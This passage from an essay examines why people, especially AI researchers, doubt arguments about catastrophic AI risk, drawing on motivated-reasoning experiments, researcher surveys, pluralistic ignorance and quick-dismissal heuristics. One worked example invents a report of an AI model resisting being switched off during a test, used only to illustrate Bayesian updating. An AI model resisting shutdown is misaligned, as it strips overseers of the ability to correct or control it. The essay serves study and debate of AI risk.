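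Kunda stressed that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Wishes should therefore influence beliefs most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is on AI risk. Bengio's history fits this pattern, since he could easily justify ignoring the risk while human-level AI seemed remote, but no longer could after GPT-4. But an unbiased person who thought human-level AI was remote would have changed their mind at the same time.

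### Four things a sceptic might protect

Russell's "lifelong vocation" covers both a person's income and their sense of having done something worthwhile, though a person can have one without the other. Tribalism is different from both. Psychologists have separate names for several kinds of defensiveness, and each kind should appear in different people.

The simplest version of this view is that sceptics are protecting their livelihoods. If governments acted on the AI risk argument, some researchers could lose funding, jobs or the value of their shares.

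A threat to self-image works through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. For example, people may believe that their work does good and also that it may help cause a catastrophe. They can relieve the discomfort by changing one of the beliefs or changing their work. Kunda mentions the psychologist Elliot Aronson's account of how a smoker might talk himself out of the idea that smoking is harmful.

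Identity-protective cognition is a tendency to resist evidence that would put a person at odds with a group they belong to. Unlike the fear of looking odd to colleagues, it affects what people believe in private as well as what they are willing to say. Russell quotes a reply to Elon Musk in which Mark Zuckerberg treats a warning about AI as an attack from the other side. Zuckerberg said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell answers that nobody thinks nuclear safety engineers are against electricity.

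Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to act or to make up one's own mind. The AI risk argument often comes with a demand, such as a pause in research, and a listener may object to the premises because they dislike the demand.

| What is under threat | Prediction for an AI researcher | Prediction for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Livelihood | Doubt increases with the share of income that depends on building more capable AI | Little effect, except on people who profit from AI. People who expect AI to take their jobs have the opposite motive |
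| Self-image | Doubt is greatest among those who have contributed most, and continues after they retire | Little effect, because few people have helped to build AI |
| Group identity | Doubt increases when outsiders criticise the field, and falls when respected insiders raise the same concern | Doubt follows political or cultural camps once these have taken sides |
| Freedom of choice | Doubt increases when the argument comes with a call to restrict research | Doubt increases when someone tells people to give up AI tools they like |

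The first two rows give most of the public little reason to be defensive, so the explanation fits researchers much better. Peace of mind is the main exception, since anyone can find the subject frightening. Bengio calls it "truly horrible" even to entertain such thoughts, and says he wishes on some days that he could brush them away. But frightened people would probably change the subject rather than argue that machines will be easy to control.

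The surveys of AI researchers provide little support for the predictions about livelihood and self-image. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, as we would expect if they felt their livelihoods were threatened. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and the two groups barely differed on self-preservation drives. In Gates's interviews, researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments for concern, the opposite of what we would expect if professional standing made people defensive. But a university's rank is a crude measure of what its researchers have at stake, and neither Field nor Gates set out to measure defensiveness.

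Group identity can shift opinions without any new evidence. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) report an online experiment with a representative sample of 12,960 Americans. They made an economic or a cultural conflict more salient to participants without giving them any news, and disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8 to 35 per cent. The researchers attribute this to stereotypes, which magnify existing differences between the groups in conflict. Their explanation doesn't require anyone to feel threatened. If AI became the subject of a conflict between such groups, opinions about the risk could move apart in the same way, and an observer might wrongly conclude that one side was in denial.

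### What happens when people meet unwelcome arguments

The main experiments on motivated reasoning concern politics. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published the best known of them in 2006. They showed Stony Brook University students with strong views on affirmative action or gun control impassioned arguments from real interest groups on both sides. After reading this balanced set of arguments, many of the students held their original view more strongly. Taber and Lodge argued that political subjects carry an emotional charge, so merely reading about them prompts people to defend their side. They also proposed two mechanisms: people argue against unwelcome arguments more than welcome ones, and they judge the welcome ones to be stronger.

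Later researchers had trouble finding the same hardening of opinion. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, for example, did not find it in three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. A defender of Taber and Lodge could object that many participants in such studies do not care enough about the issue to defend their opinion. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, designed five experiments to address this objection. They asked each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that position during the survey.

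| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Effect on their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,141 | Four short, civil arguments for or against their position, or two of each | No clear change in strength; slightly less certainty in one group |
| 2 | 1,313 | The same, a week after stating their position | No clear change in strength; slightly less certainty |
| 3 | 2,000 | A passionate but civil paragraph against their position, or an unrelated text | Strength fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale |
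| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph against their position, or an unrelated text | Willingness to defend the position in public rose by 0.19 points, and willingness to bear costs for it by 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil paragraph, a hostile one or an unrelated text | The civil paragraph reduced willingness to defend the position by 0.22 points; the hostile one increased only willingness to bear costs |

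The participants treated unwelcome arguments more harshly. In the first experiment, they could comment on each argument. Those who read only supportive arguments disparaged them in about 9 per cent of their comments, compared with 25 per cent among those who read only opposing ones. For the issue they cared about, people in the second experiment rated the supportive arguments 2.7 points stronger than the opposing ones on a seven-point scale, but the gap was only about half a point for an issue that mattered less to them.

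Yet the arguments still had an effect despite this harsh treatment. The civil paragraph in the third experiment weakened people's views by about as much as successful doorstep canvassing does. Its effect was largest among the participants who knew most about politics, although many theorists of motivated reasoning expect knowledgeable people to be the best at resisting unwelcome arguments. If the same is true of AI researchers, their expertise should not make them unusually hard to persuade.

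The first two experiments also tested motive more directly. Before reading, half the participants were asked to put their feelings aside and concentrate on whether each statement was true. The others were asked not to worry about accuracy and to consider what each statement meant to them, given what they already believed. The prompts were assigned at random, so the two groups had the same opinions on average. In the second experiment, the opposing arguments lowered certainty by 0.17 points on a nine-point scale after the accuracy prompt and by 0.13 points after the other one. Each figure has a standard error of 0.07, so the difference between them could easily be chance. This result is only weak evidence against motivated reasoning, because a sentence in a survey does little to create a motive and no participant had a career at stake.

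Only the hostile paragraphs made people more committed to their positions. They included phrases such as "absolutely absurd" and told the reader to stop expecting handouts. The effect appeared on both measures in the fourth experiment but on only one in the fifth. Still, it suggests that an attack can make people defensive when the argument alone would not. A sceptic whose view is called an instantly regrettable remark may defend it because of the insult, and the critic may then take the defence as proof that the sceptic was protecting something.

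Other experiments raise doubts about group loyalty as an explanation. Velez and Liu cite work by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, who gave people persuasive messages on political issues. The messages worked nearly as well when people learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed them. If loyalty seldom blocks an argument on issues where the parties have clear positions, it may seldom do so on AI.

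### Motives or different starting points?

Differences in people's priors could also explain almost all of this behaviour. A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before hearing the argument or evidence at hand, and people with different priors will respond differently to the same evidence even if they have no wish to reach either conclusion. This objection is older than Kunda's theory. She opens her article by describing how critics in the 1970s used it to reinterpret every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning, and some theorists concluded that no experiment could settle the matter. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar objection in 2019 to research on opinions about climate change, and Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand made one in 2020 to research on political reasoning.

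In an invented example, an AI company reports that one of its models resisted being switched off during a test. Three people read the report and consider how likely it is that advanced AI systems will generally resist being switched off, a claim that is part of premise 4 of the AI risk argument. Anna and Ben both think such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Carla suspects that the company likes the publicity, so she puts the chance of such a report at 90 per cent if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false, a ratio of only 1.125.

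| Person | Prior | How much likelier the report is if the claim is true | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 3 times | 75% |
| Ben | 2% | 3 times | 6% |
| Carla | 50% | 1.125 times | 53% |

All three follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They multiply their odds before reading the report by the figure in the third column to get their odds afterwards. Ben's odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 6 per cent. Neither Ben nor Carla is defending anything, though Anna may suspect that they do not want to believe the report. Ben trusts the report exactly as much as she does, and Carla started with the same prior as Anna.

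Different priors can also explain why people judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. A doctor whose thermometer shows 45°C for a patient who seems well is right to check the thermometer. Similarly, a student with good reason to believe that the death penalty deters crime has some reason to suspect a mistake in a study that finds the opposite. MacCoun (1998) makes the related point in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that not every bias in judging research breaks the rules of good reasoning. So the 25 per cent of disparaging comments in Velez and Liu's experiment need not come from a wish to be right, since people who have thought about an issue for years may simply have answers ready.

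The objection has limits, because a motive may have shaped the prior. Ben might have arrived at 2 per cent by considering the evidence fairly, or he might have spent ten years avoiding articles that would have raised the figure. He would respond the same way today in either case. So even if sceptical researchers were shown to revise their beliefs correctly when they read something new, that would not rule out a motive.

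Bengio's belief that human-level AI was at least decades away could have been an honest estimate, which many of his colleagues shared, or a convenient one that he had little wish to re-examine. Even Bengio probably cannot tell which it was because, according to Kunda, people do not notice how their wishes influence their reasoning.

### The same charge against the concerned

People who worry about AI risk also have things to protect. Some work on it for a living and would need another job if the risk turned out to be small. Some have built their reputation on seeing the danger early. Many have friends who share the concern, and a person who has given up another career for the cause has a strong motive to think it important. Each prediction in the table has a counterpart for them. For example, they might resist reassuring evidence more when it comes with a demand to stop regulating AI.

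Russell's chapter quotes two critics who had already made this kind of charge. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, compared people worried about AI to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He wrote that people have always feared new technology because they do not know how it will affect their sense of self and their livelihoods, and that "our fearful minds fill in the details". The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that people who imagine AI taking over the world are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

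Russell objects that telling people not to listen to the other side is an ad hominem argument, which tries to discredit a message by discrediting the people who deliver it. But his own remark about a threatened vocation is also about the people who disagree with him. In his defence, he answers the five remarks as well as explaining why people make them. A psychological explanation of either side's view is useful only after somebody has shown that the reasoning is wrong, because a person can have a strong motive to believe something true.

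Some people concerned about AI risk accept that biases and motives affect their own side too. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, by Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov, discusses psychological reasons both for dismissing the risk and for being convinced of doom. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. They write that people in the field have all sorts of motivations, cognitive biases and coping mechanisms. Bengio likewise says that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he urges people with strong positions on either side to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

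People worried about AI risk can also reply that many of them had more to lose than to gain by changing their minds. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Russell had spent his career in AI before he concluded, by 2013, that superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. He lists Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who raised concerns, and none of them made a living from AI safety.

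This reply is good evidence about why people such as Bengio first became concerned, because their income, their reputation and most of their colleagues gave them reasons not to change their minds. It is much weaker evidence about why they remain concerned. Russell now directs a research centre devoted to keeping AI under human control, and Bengio has publicly staked his reputation on the danger, so both would find it harder today to say they had been mistaken. Younger people who enter AI safety straight from university never faced the earlier pressures, so the reply does not apply to them.

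A critic could add that some people enjoy believing in a coming catastrophe because it makes their own lives seem important. That is possible, but it is as hard to test as the claim that sceptics are in denial, because in both cases an observer can describe any behaviour as self-protection. The observer can say that someone who argues calmly is suppressing fear and that someone who argues angrily is revealing it.

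### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate motives from priors, researchers would have to change what people stand to lose without changing what they know. They could do this with AI researchers in four steps.

First, participants estimate how likely advanced AI systems are to resist being switched off, and say how much they trust the author of the text they will read. Everyone then reads the same argument by that author, except for the last paragraph, which describes a policy for reducing the risk. In one version the policy would end funding for work like the participant's own, and in the other it would increase that funding. Finally, participants estimate the probability again and list any flaws they found in the argument.

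The experimenters assign the versions at random, so the two groups have the same priors and the same trust in the author on average. Participants should also be told that the policy was chosen at random, or they might take a drastic policy as a sign that the author thinks the danger is great. The cost of a policy has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. If people who stand to lose their funding give a lower probability and find more flaws, a prior like Ben's cannot explain the difference.

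AI safety researchers should take part as well. For them, one policy would make their jobs unnecessary, for instance by permanently banning the systems they study, while the other would expand their field. If they find the argument stronger when it favours the policy that brings them money, that would support the charge that people concerned about AI risk are also influenced by self-interest.

A further variation would use Kunda's distinction between accuracy goals, where people want to reach the correct conclusion, and directional goals, where they want to reach a particular one. She reviews experiments by Philip Tetlock and others in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgements to someone else, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. Researchers could therefore tell half the participants at the start that they will have to defend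 their answers to people whose views they do not know. This should weaken the influence of a motive and so shrink the gap between the two versions.

The experiment would need many more people than Field's survey. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the threat shifts the average by 0.3 points, the same as the gap Field found between industry and academia, the experimenters would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. At Field's response rate of 10 per cent, they would have to email about 5,000 researchers. This would test only the threat to livelihood. The threat to self-image that Bengio describes would be much harder to test, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to spend thirty years working on AI.

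## The view that people follow their peers and their camp

Michael Page and Oliver Habryka disagreed over the first two explanations in a short Twitter exchange in 2022. Page doubted that the people building advanced AI knew about the risks, and said nobody had laid out the case clearly enough. Habryka replied that it is very hard to convince someone that their job does more harm than good. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought both had missed the main obstacle. He believed that researchers who become worried about AI seldom tell their colleagues, so the worry does not spread.

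### Why worried researchers might keep quiet

Bensinger agreed that many researchers had never heard the argument in detail. But he did not blame a lack of good material, since he could point to dozens of introductions in every style. He also thought self-interest played only a small part. He argued that researchers could talk far more about AGI without coming close to having to resign, and that many could easily find other good jobs.

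He gave three reasons why a researcher who changes their mind rarely says so loudly:

- The subject sounds odd, and nobody wants to look like a strange outsider.
- Colleagues may take the worry as an attack on their field.
- It fits no scientific routine. Scientists seldom forecast a technology far ahead, or hold back research because of its long-term effects. People worried about AI keep citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed limits on genetic engineering, partly because it was so unusual.

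Bensinger also thought that AI researchers are under two conflicting pressures. They want their work to sound important, which means playing up what AI could do, and they want to sound serious, which means playing it down. He listed seven ways they avoid the problem. The table's right-hand column, which is not taken from Bensinger, adds a sincere reason for doing the same thing.

| What researchers do, according to Bensinger | A sincere reason for doing it |
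|---|---|
| Keep quiet and turn to other matters | They have considered the risk and think it a low priority |
| Argue about whether "AGI" is the right label | People use the term in different senses and talk past each other |
| Mention long-term effects only vaguely, or stick to familiar goals such as curing cancer | Nobody knows the details |
| Say that huge effects will come someday, but not soon | They expect progress to take many decades |
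| Say that the effects will come gradually | Many earlier technologies spread slowly enough for people to adapt |
| Say that thinking about the future is not a scientist's job | Forecasting is a separate skill, and many scientists are bad at it |
| Call it irresponsible even to raise the subject | Speculation can frighten people and lead to bad policy |

Bensinger mainly complains that researchers take these positions without defending them. They say "someday" but give no dates, probabilities or signs to watch for. He accepts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued openly for a slow transition. So we can tell an evasion from an opinion by asking for the reasons. When Gates did this in interviews, most of the researchers who rejected the arguments had reasons.

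### Pluralistic ignorance

If Bensinger is right, a field could contain many worried people who each think they are almost alone. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where members of a group privately doubt a view that they wrongly assume the others accept. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early survey of American college students by Daniel Katz. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but they believed they were in the minority, and most of them consistently voted against admission.

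People misjudge their peers' views in two ways. In a small group, they misread each other's reactions. Students lost in a lecture, for example, see that nobody else has a question and conclude that everyone else understands. In a large group, people judge by the most visible members, who may be unusual. Students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal ones were the most vocal. AI researchers could therefore either underestimate or overestimate their colleagues' concern about AI risk. They will overestimate it if the most worried people are also the most vocal.

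A simple model shows how the silence could last. In a laboratory of 20 people, 12 privately think the risk deserves discussion, but none of them will raise it first. One will speak once one other person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for twelve. Nobody speaks, so each of the 12 sees 19 apparently calm colleagues. If a visitor raises the subject, the first colleague joins in, then the second, and eventually all 12. But if the colleague who was waiting for three speakers waits for five instead, the discussion stops after the visitor and two colleagues have spoken.

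The model explains why Bensinger wanted worried people to be blunt, since one person can sometimes start a conversation that many were waiting for. It also shows that outsiders can learn little from silence, because a laboratory where only two people cared about the risk would look as calm as one where many worried but said nothing. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask researchers privately what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

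### What researchers believe about one another

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of everyone who had done so. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their peers would agree.

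They were sometimes badly wrong about each other. On average, they expected 47 per cent to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They also underestimated how many wanted more use of insights from neighbouring disciplines, expecting 53 per cent when the figure was 82 per cent. So there was pluralistic ignorance in this field, and the method could detect it.

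However, respondents judged their peers' views on AGI well. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57 per cent thought recent work was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents guessed that their peers would split in much the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a worried majority believes itself to be a small minority.

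The result does not quite refute Bensinger. Someone can think AGI matters without expecting it to escape human control. People may also know that half their colleagues take AGI seriously and still find it awkward to mention at work. 37 per cent of the respondents heard about the survey through Twitter, so they may have known more than most about what their peers were debating.

The team also asked about catastrophe, and 36 per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause one this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is weak evidence of hidden alarm, because people understood the question in very different ways, according to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a note by a member of the team. Some were thinking of a system that malfunctions in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch. One reader replied to the note that they had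 expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or see it as a potential catastrophe. People worried about AI can evidently underestimate how many researchers share some of their concern.

In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Bensinger cited another survey from 2022, in which 48 per cent of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. He called the public mood in the field "wildly out of step" with that figure. He attributed the difference partly to the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency fail to act because the others look calm.

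A commenter on the post offered a less dramatic explanation. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers contacted had answered that survey, and those who did may not have had a settled view. People will name a probability if asked, but many scientists give little weight to abstract arguments without direct evidence and do not see extinction as a real possibility. If the commenter is right, these scientists are calm in public because they are not privately worried.

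A much larger survey gives this explanation some support. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 free-text replies into categories.

| Main worry | Share of replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
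| Effect on jobs | 7.1 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3 |

More researchers worried most about hype than about existential risk, and even with alignment and control included, the total for existential risk is at most about 7 per cent. Researchers have little reason to fear their colleagues' opinions when answering a questionnaire, so if many were privately alarmed, more should have said so. The share was also about the same in universities and in industry, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* If researchers were keeping quiet to protect their livelihoods, it should have been lower in industry.

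The wording limits what we can conclude from this survey. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent might still name misinformation, because it is happening now. The 48 per cent and 3 per cent figures can therefore both be right. Together they suggest that many researchers regard catastrophe as possible but seldom think about it, which would explain most of their silence even if no one is hiding their views.

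### Whether open letters broke the silence

An open letter directly remedies pluralistic ignorance, because everyone can see who has signed and knows that everyone else can see it too. Two prominent ones appeared in the spring of 2023. A letter in March called for a pause in the largest AI experiments and attracted more than 33,000 signatures. A statement on AI risk followed in May, with more than 500 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, a researcher who mentioned the risk could no longer seem to be the only person who believed in it.

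The letters probably made the subject more respectable. According to RAI UK's article, the language of existential risk has grown from a niche ideology in Silicon Valley into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI. But the UCL researchers ran their survey more than a year after the letters, and few respondents put existential risk first. If the letters had freed many people to voice a concern they had been hiding, more respondents should have put it first.

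AI employees published another public letter in July 2026, a further sign that people inside the industry are willing to speak. The letter alone does not show whether the signatories had been worried for years or had recently changed their minds. Pluralistic ignorance would explain only the first case.

### How an opinion becomes a badge

People may also stay silent because of what an opinion seems to reveal about them. In reply to Bensinger, a researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory described raising AGI safety over lunch as a faux pas. Colleagues found it distracting and rude. They also took it as a sign that the speaker belonged to the LessWrong crowd, and so guessed that the speaker had the wrong views on sexism and social justice.

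None of those views bears on the five premises of the AI risk argument. But once listeners use an opinion to work out which side someone is on, holding it carries a social penalty, whatever the evidence, and anyone who changes their mind seems to be changing sides. According to Field, the online debate has become tribal, and people use "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults. A doomer expects AI to cause disaster, while an accelerationist wants AI to develop as fast as possible and sees caution and regulation as the greater danger. Both words make it harder to hold a view in between, such as that the risk is perhaps 5 per cent and deserves some research.

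Identity-protective cognition could then turn this outward pressure into sincere belief.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

One of the sharpest divisions is between two groups that both worry about AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) describes AI ethics as concerned mainly with present harms, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and AI safety as concerned mainly with losing control of much more capable systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had thought the two terms meant roughly the same thing until he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

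The AI ethics and AI safety camps quarrel mostly about attention. Jack Stilgoe, who worked on the UCL survey, has complained that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Häggström, who sympathises with AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from AI ethics. This may be weak evidence of which side is more tolerant, since people who already have the public's attention have less need to ask for it.

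Two studies count against the idea that attention to either AI safety or AI ethics must come at the expense of the other, though Häggström calls neither conclusive. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald, who looked at various measures of interest in AI ethics after the 2023 letters and found that the field gained attention and resources over the rest of that year. But public interest in everything to do with AI was growing at the time, so AI ethics might have gained even more without the letters. Daniel Friedrich avoided that problem with an experiment, in which participants who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on the problems AI ethics deals with.

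He then asks why many AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. Since they seldom explain what is wrong with the arguments, he thinks a psychological explanation is in order, and he offers three speculations:

- Speakers often open a talk by joking that they will not be discussing the Terminator. They may do so only to seem sensible, but after enough repetition they may come to believe that the subject is silly.
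- Many AI ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a disaster that kills everyone does not fit that pattern.
- AI safety researchers have often appealed to the huge number of people who might live in the distant future. This may have given others the impression that the danger is remote. Häggström now prefers to say that the people at risk are alive today.

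The first two have the same weakness as Russell's diagnosis of his colleagues, because they infer a motive from the poor quality of an argument. Häggström also overlooks simpler explanations. Someone who studies biased hiring software may have nothing to say about superintelligence because it is not their subject. And some critics he places in the ethics camp do give reasons. Melanie Mitchell, for example, rejected the idea that a superintelligent system would not care about human values.

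Häggström's account of the alliances is better evidence that people are choosing camps. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Mitchell joined Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, in arguing against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI is not an existential threat. Häggström thinks the ethics and safety camps should unite against the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres groups the safety camp with the accelerationists, because both have roots in movements that hope for a transformed human future. On Torres's view, people who now call for a slowdown will join the race once they think alignment is solved.

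Torres may be right about the history, but where an idea comes from does not show whether it is true. Still, the argument gives people on the ethics side a reason to distrust anything that people in AI safety say. They can then dismiss a claim because of the camp it comes from, without addressing the reasons for it.

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Some sceptics are also distrustful because they suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful or to divert attention from present harms. Companies do have such motives. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the May 2023 statement and then, as Häggström points out, kept racing to build more capable systems.

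If talk of extinction were good advertising, though, we might expect more companies to use it. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, praised the benefits of generative AI to shareholders in April 2024 without mentioning extinction. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction on television in June 2023, he called for regulation but avoided the question. Both had products to sell and evidently saw no advantage in frightening customers. The suspicion that the warnings are advertising also fails to explain those of academics such as Bengio, who gained no customers by changing his mind in 2023.

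Listeners are right to give a company's warning less weight if they suspect it is marketing, as Carla did in the example of the model that resisted being switched off. But the company's motive is irrelevant to an argument whose premises they can check.

### Whether the parties have taken sides

In the United States, concern about AI does not yet divide the parties. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2025. The same report shows that the gap between the parties had narrowed from about 13 points in 2023 to 1, as the Democratic figure rose from 46 per cent and the Republican figure fell by 9 points. By June 2026 the national figure was 52 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults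 concerned about AI* (2026).

These questions concern AI in daily life, and someone may answer with jobs or fake videos in mind. A poll from April 2025 comes closer to the AI risk argument. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 56 per cent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and that concern about AI's effects was fairly similar in the two parties. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two thirds of Americans in a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between parties.

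There are some early signs of sorting, in which people bring their opinions into line with their party. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on a survey in which 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. That may have little to do with AI, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. But if Republican concern keeps falling while Democratic concern rises, Democrats will become the more concerned party and a new partisan divide will open.

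Climate change is an obvious precedent, since it became one of the most partisan questions in American politics even though scientists largely agree about its cause. It also offers good evidence of pluralistic ignorance. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people across 11 countries underestimated how many others believe in human-caused climate change. Miller attributes such errors partly to the extensive media coverage of climate change deniers. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) reports that Americans also underestimate how much others care about future generations, a subject closer to AI risk.

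The comparison with climate change has limits. Climate scientists have measured a rise in temperature and broadly agree on its cause, so a person who follows their party in denying it is ignoring what most experts say. But AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so a person who follows their camp in either direction will find experts there. In the one field where researchers' beliefs about their peers' views on AGI have been tested, those beliefs were largely right, so the public's tendency to underestimate others' concern about climate may not extend to AI researchers.

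### Conformity among the concerned

Sceptics report the same kind of social pressure from the other side. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who studies the failures of AI systems, compares going to a conference on AGI risk with attending a service of someone else's religion. He describes the people there as friendly, well-meaning experts, but says they made him feel that his doubts showed a lack of imagination, an ignorance of the latest developments or even a lack of empathy.

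In policy meetings, Salvaggio noticed that people who raised doubts would first apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they were not. He thinks this earned them credibility by showing loyalty to the group. It could also produce pluralistic ignorance, in which several people in a room privately doubt that AGI is near, but each hears the others deny being sceptics and concludes that they are the only one. Bensinger thinks something similar happens to worried researchers elsewhere. Salvaggio's account is one person's impression, though, and he firmly rejects the idea that AGI is close, so he may have mistaken some ordinary disagreement for social pressure.

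Other critics object to the influence of the effective altruism movement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one who says that more and more people are reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda". The article concerns surveys by AI Impacts, the group that produced the 48 per cent figure Bensinger cites. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that she could hardly prevent criticism of her associations, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI risk. Her answer is a fair reply to the charge that she ignores the other side, but it doesn't show how her colleagues treat people who find those counterarguments persuasive.

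Some people complain that the AI safety community is too optimistic. A forum post, *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, claims that the range of acceptable opinion there is as narrow as in any other ideological group, and that people ignore anyone who follows the argument to its most hopeless conclusion. Salvaggio thinks the community leans too far the other way, so the two complaints can't both be right about its direction, though both could be right that holding an unusual view there is uncomfortable, as it is in most groups. Trammell's selection effect would also produce broad agreement without any pressure, because people who found the arguments weak would have left.

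Michael and colleagues' method would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask people in AI safety for their own p(doom) and their guess at the average among colleagues. If doubters consistently overestimated the average, that would suggest that people were hiding their doubts. If they guessed correctly, selection would better explain the agreement.

For now, the best evidence of conformity comes from Häggström, who sympathises with AI safety and has no obvious reason to make it look bad. He recalls that talk of slowing down AI was more or less taboo among safety researchers, who were afraid of looking like Luddites, and that this began to change only around 2022. Many of them avoided the subject for years, even though they already believed that AI might kill everyone and slowing down was one of the most obvious responses.

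## The view that quick dismissal is reasonable

People reject most of the alarming claims they hear without examining them, and they are usually right to. The fourth explanation of scepticism is that people dismiss the AI risk argument in the same way. They hear more warnings than they have time to check, so they use a few quick tests to decide which to look into, and the warning about AI fails those tests. They need not be ignorant, defensive or loyal to a camp to dismiss it.

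### Krueger's eight rules of thumb

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who is himself worried about AI risk, set out this explanation in a 2019 web post, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Krueger points out that considering an argument properly takes a lot of time, so people must decide whether to consider it before they know how good it is. He thinks many AI researchers have never given the AI risk argument that time, and that on some level they may be right not to. He writes that people who make the argument can look like flat-earthers at first glance.

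Krueger lists eight rules that count against it, wording each as someone who barely knew the subject might. The table paraphrases these rules, and the ratings in the right-hand column are not his.

| Rule of thumb | Weight against the AI risk argument in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders such as Elon Musk worry about this | None |
| People have always predicted disaster from new technology, and the world got better | Considerable |
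| Nobody can explain concretely how it would happen | Some |
| The idea comes from science fiction | Little |
| No test could prove it wrong | Some |
| Extreme predictions seldom come true | Considerable |
| The AI systems I train are stupid | Little |
| It is too far off to plan for | Little |

The rule about outsiders was already wrong in 2019, as Krueger knew. Russell had been warning about AI for years by then, and Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies have since done so too. A sceptic can still correctly say that experts disagree, but disagreement is a reason to look into a claim, whereas near-unanimous rejection would be a reason not to.

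Progress in AI has weakened the rules about stupid systems and distant dangers, which both once reassured Bengio. Few researchers could call the leading systems of 2026 stupid. Researchers still disagree about when AI will surpass people, but someone who thinks it might happen within 20 years can't put off the question as easily as someone who expects it to take a century.

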